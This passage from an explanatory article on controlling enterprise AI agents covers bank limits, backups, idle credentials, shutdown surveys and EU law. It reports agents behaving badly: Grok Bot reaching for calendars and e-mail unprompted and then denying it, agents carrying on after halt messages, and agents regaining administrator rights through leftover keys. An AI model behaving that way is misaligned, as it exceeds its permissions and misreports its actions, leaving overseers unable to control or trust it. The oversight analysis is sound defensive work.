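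| Limiting how long an agent can keep working | One |
| Limiting how much work an agent can do | One |
| Keeping passwords and activity records out of agents' reach | One, though three said that banks had strengthened existing access controls |
| Testing backup processes for loans, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews | One |

A measure that only one of Reuters' sources mentioned may still be common, since each source could know only part of what the banks are doing. The banks were only reviewing kill switches and studying how to detect borrowed credentials, so some may not yet have a working kill switch or a way to detect borrowed credentials.

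Most of these limits apply to every agent before it does anything suspicious. They reduce H in the expected-loss formula for all of the operator's later options.

Keeping passwords away from agents makes a later restriction more complete. In July OpenAI's agents regained administrator rights with keys that earlier agents had left in storage. If a program outside the model adds the password to each request, the agent never sees it and can't save a copy. Keeping activity records out of agents' reach protects the investigation, because an agent that can edit its own log can delete the evidence, as Schulte did at the CIA. An agent that has obtained an employee's credentials is harder to stop, because it will still have the employee's access after a bank revokes everything it issued to the agent.

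One source described the banks as treating agents more like employees, with clearly defined credentials, permissions and limits. If a bank's access programme includes a rule like NIST's control on transfers, the bank should review an agent's old permissions when it gives the agent a new task. But somebody has to record the new task as a transfer, which is easy to forget when only one paragraph of the agent's instructions has changed.

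### How a backup process lowers the cost of suspension

The three functions for which banks are testing backups differ in how long they can wait. A loan application can usually wait a few hours, but suspending a fraud-detection agent causes harm because payments then go out unchecked. Without a backup, a bank that suspects its fraud-detection agent must either keep using it or hold up its customers' payments.

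A backup process reduces C_full, the value of the work lost under full suspension. In the invoice example, suspension costs $40,000 in lost work and becomes cheaper than scoping once the probability of harm exceeds 16.7%. If trained clerks can take over quickly and halve the lost work to $20,000, while scoping still costs $15,000, the threshold falls to about 3.3% ($5,000 divided by $150,000). A single alarm, which implies a 4.3% probability of harm, is then enough to justify suspension.

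The backup saves the company only about $1,500 after that one alarm, because scoping was already a good option. After two independent alarms, when the company would have suspended the agent anyway, the backup saves the full $20,000. These savings have to cover the cost of training the clerks and rehearsing the switch, so a backup makes most sense where alarms are frequent or an interruption is very expensive.

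A backup also needs its own access. If the backup is a second agent with permanent keys to the supplier files, the company has added another way for the data to leak. The company can avoid most of this extra exposure by activating the backup's keys only during a suspension.

Few organisations seem to have rehearsed much of this. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), supported by Rubrik, which sells data-recovery software, surveyed more than 800 business decision-makers in nine countries. Only 30% had robust, fully tested ways to roll back what an agent had done, and 43% said their recovery processes did not cover all agents or types of incident. A company that has not tested how to undo an agent's work has probably not tested how to carry on without the agent either, although these are different tasks.

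Somebody also needs the authority to stop the agent. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* points out that when a vendor builds AI into a company's software, it may be unclear whether the vendor or the company's chief information officer should decide. If they spend hours working that out, a tested backup is of little use in the meantime.

### Idle agents that keep their credentials

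Companies often leave access in place without deciding to. Arrakis Security, which sells security products, examined thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks. According to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, about 76% of the enabled agents had no recorded run in 60 days but still had credentials and connections to company systems.

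Sixty days is a short limit for counting an agent as idle. An agent that prepares quarterly accounts would count as idle for about a month in every quarter. The 44% of agents that had not run in 180 days are much more likely to be abandoned, though a few may do annual jobs. Arrakis studied its own customers, who may not be typical. It also benefits from alarming figures.

These agents have lost their duties but kept their access, like the clerk who moved from supplier records to payments. But the agents' work stopped without anyone taking it away, which makes the leftover access harder to notice. The time limit in NIST's control on transfers starts at a formal transfer, and an agent that falls out of use never has one. Tal Baron, Arrakis's chief executive, said that nobody removes anything because in most companies nobody owns the agent.

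An idle agent is most dangerous when an outsider can start it. About a quarter of the dormant agents, or roughly 19 of every 100 enabled agents, would run in response to an unsigned request from outside the organisation. In some cases, anyone who knew the right web address could start the agent. If a company replaced its invoice agent but left the old one enabled, an attacker could restart the old one by sending it a forged invoice. The agent would still have its access to supplier files, and no clerk would be checking its output.

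Removing this access should be easy to justify, since the company loses no work when it cuts off an idle agent. The company could make credentials expire after 60 days without a run, though somebody would then have to renew the quarterly agent's access four times a year. Arrakis found that 19% of agents instead had keys that never expire embedded in their settings.

1Password, which sells password and credential management, found a similar pattern among agents still in use when it surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American companies in May and June 2026. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) reports that 40% of the developers surveyed gave agents access that continues after the task ends. At about four in ten organisations, agents could reach data that nobody had approved for them.

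Expiry dates on credentials can also cause outages. A network administrator in the same survey described a major one that began when an agent used an expired credential. Nobody noticed the problem until systems failed, and finding the cause took a long time because the company kept almost no records of non-human accounts. A company should list which agents depend on which credentials before it starts letting credentials expire.

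A careful list of an agent's own permissions may still miss some of the information it can get. Arrakis found agents that could pass a task to another agent, which ran under its own credentials and returned the result. If the invoice agent loses access to the supplier files but can still ask a reporting agent to summarise them, it can get the same information. Scoping an agent should include checking which other agents answer its requests.

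### Grok Bot and the limits of an instruction

Grok Bot is a suite of AI assistants that xAI sells to companies. NewCore, which sells a gateway that controls agents' access to other services, gave its employees Grok Bot accounts and connected them through the gateway. The gateway could hold a request until the employee approved it on a phone, and rejected it if the employee didn't answer within three minutes. NewCore's *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026) describes 31 requests over five days that nobody had asked for. Two bots tried to reach calendars, e-mail and other work applications, sometimes while the employee's laptop was closed. None of the requests reached any data.

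The researchers set up the second bot to confirm what they had seen on the first account. SocialMag's *Grok Bot poursuit ses vérifications malgré les refus répétés d'un salarié* reports that the employee assigned the bot a few limited tasks, such as reviewing proposed code changes, and approved each read separately. The bot offered four times to do further work automatically, including a morning summary and an evening count of code changes. The employee declined each time, and the bot replied that it would stop offering. Their last conversation ended at 16:14. At 7:46 the next morning, the bot tried to read the employee's calendar, then tried every application it had ever been connected to.

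Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* describes the bots as continuing after people told them to stop. That is slightly too strong, at least for the exchange it quotes. The bot agreed not to set up recurring check-ins and to stop offering them, which is not quite the same as agreeing to stop reading.

xAI's support staff told NewCore that a built-in background feature had caused the requests and that neither users nor administrators could switch it off. The platform's servers started these checks outside the conversation. Even a perfectly obedient model could not have prevented them from starting, because the model did not control the schedule. In Munirathinam's experiments, by contrast, agents received a message telling them to halt and carried on anyway. An instruction can therefore fail because the model disregards it or because the model doesn't control the activity.

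When the researchers asked the bot what it had done, it denied making any requests. According to SocialMag, NewCore thought this was probably because the background checks did not appear in the history the model could consult. The false answer may therefore not have been a deliberate lie, but it would still have misled an investigator who had no other record.

The gateway worked because it did not depend on the model or on xAI. It blocked requests by default, so they failed even when the employee was asleep. It also covered reading, which many approval systems leave out. Playtech's *Grok, inteligența artificială a lui Elon Musk, a încercat să acceseze e-mailuri* reports that all 31 requests were attempts to read, although the connected applications could also send e-mail and change calendar entries. Limiting the agent to read-only tools would not have stopped any of them. But approval by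 phone also blocks useful work whenever the employee is unavailable, and a gateway controls only the requests that pass through it.

xAI's own documentation describes both instructions and enforced limits. In xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, the company explains that no switch stops bots from messaging one another, and advises users to tell them not to and to ask each bot to remember the rule. It also suggests hiding a bot or turning off its notifications to keep it quiet, which makes its activity less visible without restricting it. xAI's *Settings and notifications* describes a firmer control. An administrator at a large customer can prevent Grok Bot from sending its web traffic through an employee's computer, and the employee can't reverse the setting. A company that has taken a bot off a task should look for a control like this before relying on the bot's memory of an instruction.

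On 12 November, eight days after NewCore reported the problem, xAI let administrators turn off the background checks but left them on by default.

NewCore has a commercial interest in these findings. Its detailed evidence covers two accounts, and nobody has publicly verified the logs. The company behind Grok Bot did not answer Ars Technica's questions, according to UA.News' *Grok Bot sent 31 data access requests without user commands*. But the new switch supports NewCore's central claim that customers previously could not turn the feature off. It is still unknown how often the feature has read data at companies without a gateway, or whether that has harmed anyone.

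### How quickly organisations can stop an agent

The best survey on this question comes from ISACA, a professional association for IT audit, governance and security professionals that sells training and certificates but no security software. ISACA (2026) asked respondents how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident. Three security and AI companies sponsored surveys with similar questions. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* describes Salt Security's survey, and TechRadar's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* describes one that Harris Poll conducted for Dataiku. The third is Akeyless' *Two-Thirds of Enterprises Suspect AI Agents Have Already Accessed Unauthorized Data* (2026).

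| Survey | Respondents | Answers | Sponsor's business |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA | More than 3,400 professionals worldwide | 56% don't know how quickly they could halt an AI system; 32% believe they could within an hour; 7% would need longer | Training and certificates |
| Salt Security | More than 380 security and technology professionals | 17.5% can automatically stop an agent that behaves unexpectedly | Security software |
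| Harris Poll for Dataiku | 685 chief information officers in eight countries | 68% of the British respondents would need more than 24 hours to identify a rogue agent and limit its impact | AI platforms and management tools |
| Akeyless | 400 IT and security leaders in the United States and Britain | 14 hours on average to detect a compromised agent, then nearly a week to contain and remediate | Identity security |

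In ISACA's *The AI security gap*, 32% of respondents said that they could halt an AI system within an hour, but only 12% said that their organisation had a documented shutdown process that it tested regularly. Most of the 32% were therefore guessing, without a regularly tested process to base their answer on. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* reports that another 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process at all. ISACA's European respondents gave similar answers. Of the 681 in SecurityBrief UK's *European firms lack AI shutdown plans, survey finds* (2026), 59% did not know how quickly they could stop an AI system and 21% said that they could do so within half an hour.

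ISACA published these answers in March 2026, before the summer's incidents, so some organisations may have improved since. It also asked about AI systems in general, which include chatbots without tools. Salt Security's question is closer to the problem of cutting off one agent. Most of its respondents could intervene only manually or by taking the application offline. Taking it offline stops everything the application does, which makes suspending one agent more disruptive and may tempt organisations to leave a suspect agent running.

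None of these figures distinguishes between stopping an agent's process and revoking its credentials. An organisation can accurately report a shutdown time of ten minutes even if the agent's mailbox token keeps working until evening. The Akeyless figure also combines containment with repair, so the agent may lose its access well before the week is over. In the same survey, 61% had revoked or replaced an agent's credentials because they suspected exposure, which suggests that many organisations know how to do it.

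If the 14-hour figure is roughly right, most organisations would detect a fast leak only after it had finished. The invoice agent can copy all 2,000 supplier files in four hours. A limit of 50 files a day would help far more than a slightly faster response, because at most 400 files would leak even if the company needed eight days to detect and contain the agent. This is a good reason to use the banks' limits on time and volume, especially at companies with slow security teams.

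Surveys are less useful for estimating how often agents misbehave. Harris Poll found that 31% of chief information officers had seen an agent break a policy in a way that affected the business or a customer. In Salt Security's survey, 49.8% of respondents had confirmed or suspected an unintended or unauthorised action in the past year. In Economist Enterprise's survey, 98% reported a disruptive incident involving agents. A company cannot use any of these numbers as p in the formula, because the questions differ too much and the surveys count organisations with at least one incident, whereas p is the probability that a particular agent will do harm. All three sponsors also sell products that address the problem.

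### What EU law requires

Article 26(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations to suspend their use of a "high-risk" system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. High-risk systems include ones that assess people's creditworthiness or sort job applications. Because fundamental rights include the protection of personal data, a leak of customers' records could be grounds for suspension.

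The EU AI Act classes credit assessment as high-risk but exempts fraud detection. Article 26(5) might therefore require a bank in the EU to suspend its lending agent in circumstances where the bank could keep a fraud-detection agent running. An ordinary invoice agent would probably not be high-risk either.

Article 26(5) contains no milder measure such as scoping and no reference to credentials. A company that stops giving an agent work has arguably suspended its use, even if the agent can still open every file. The company then has to remove any remaining access on its own initiative.

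Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing one can interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For a trading agent, a safe state might mean closing or hedging its open positions before it stops. IT Brew reports that two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026 that would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to halt them.

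Neither European article applies yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Most agents run on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 has allowed the European Commission to request that a provider of such a model comply with its obligations, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has uncovered, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall could stop many companies' agents at once, but each company would still have to revoke its agents' credentials itself.
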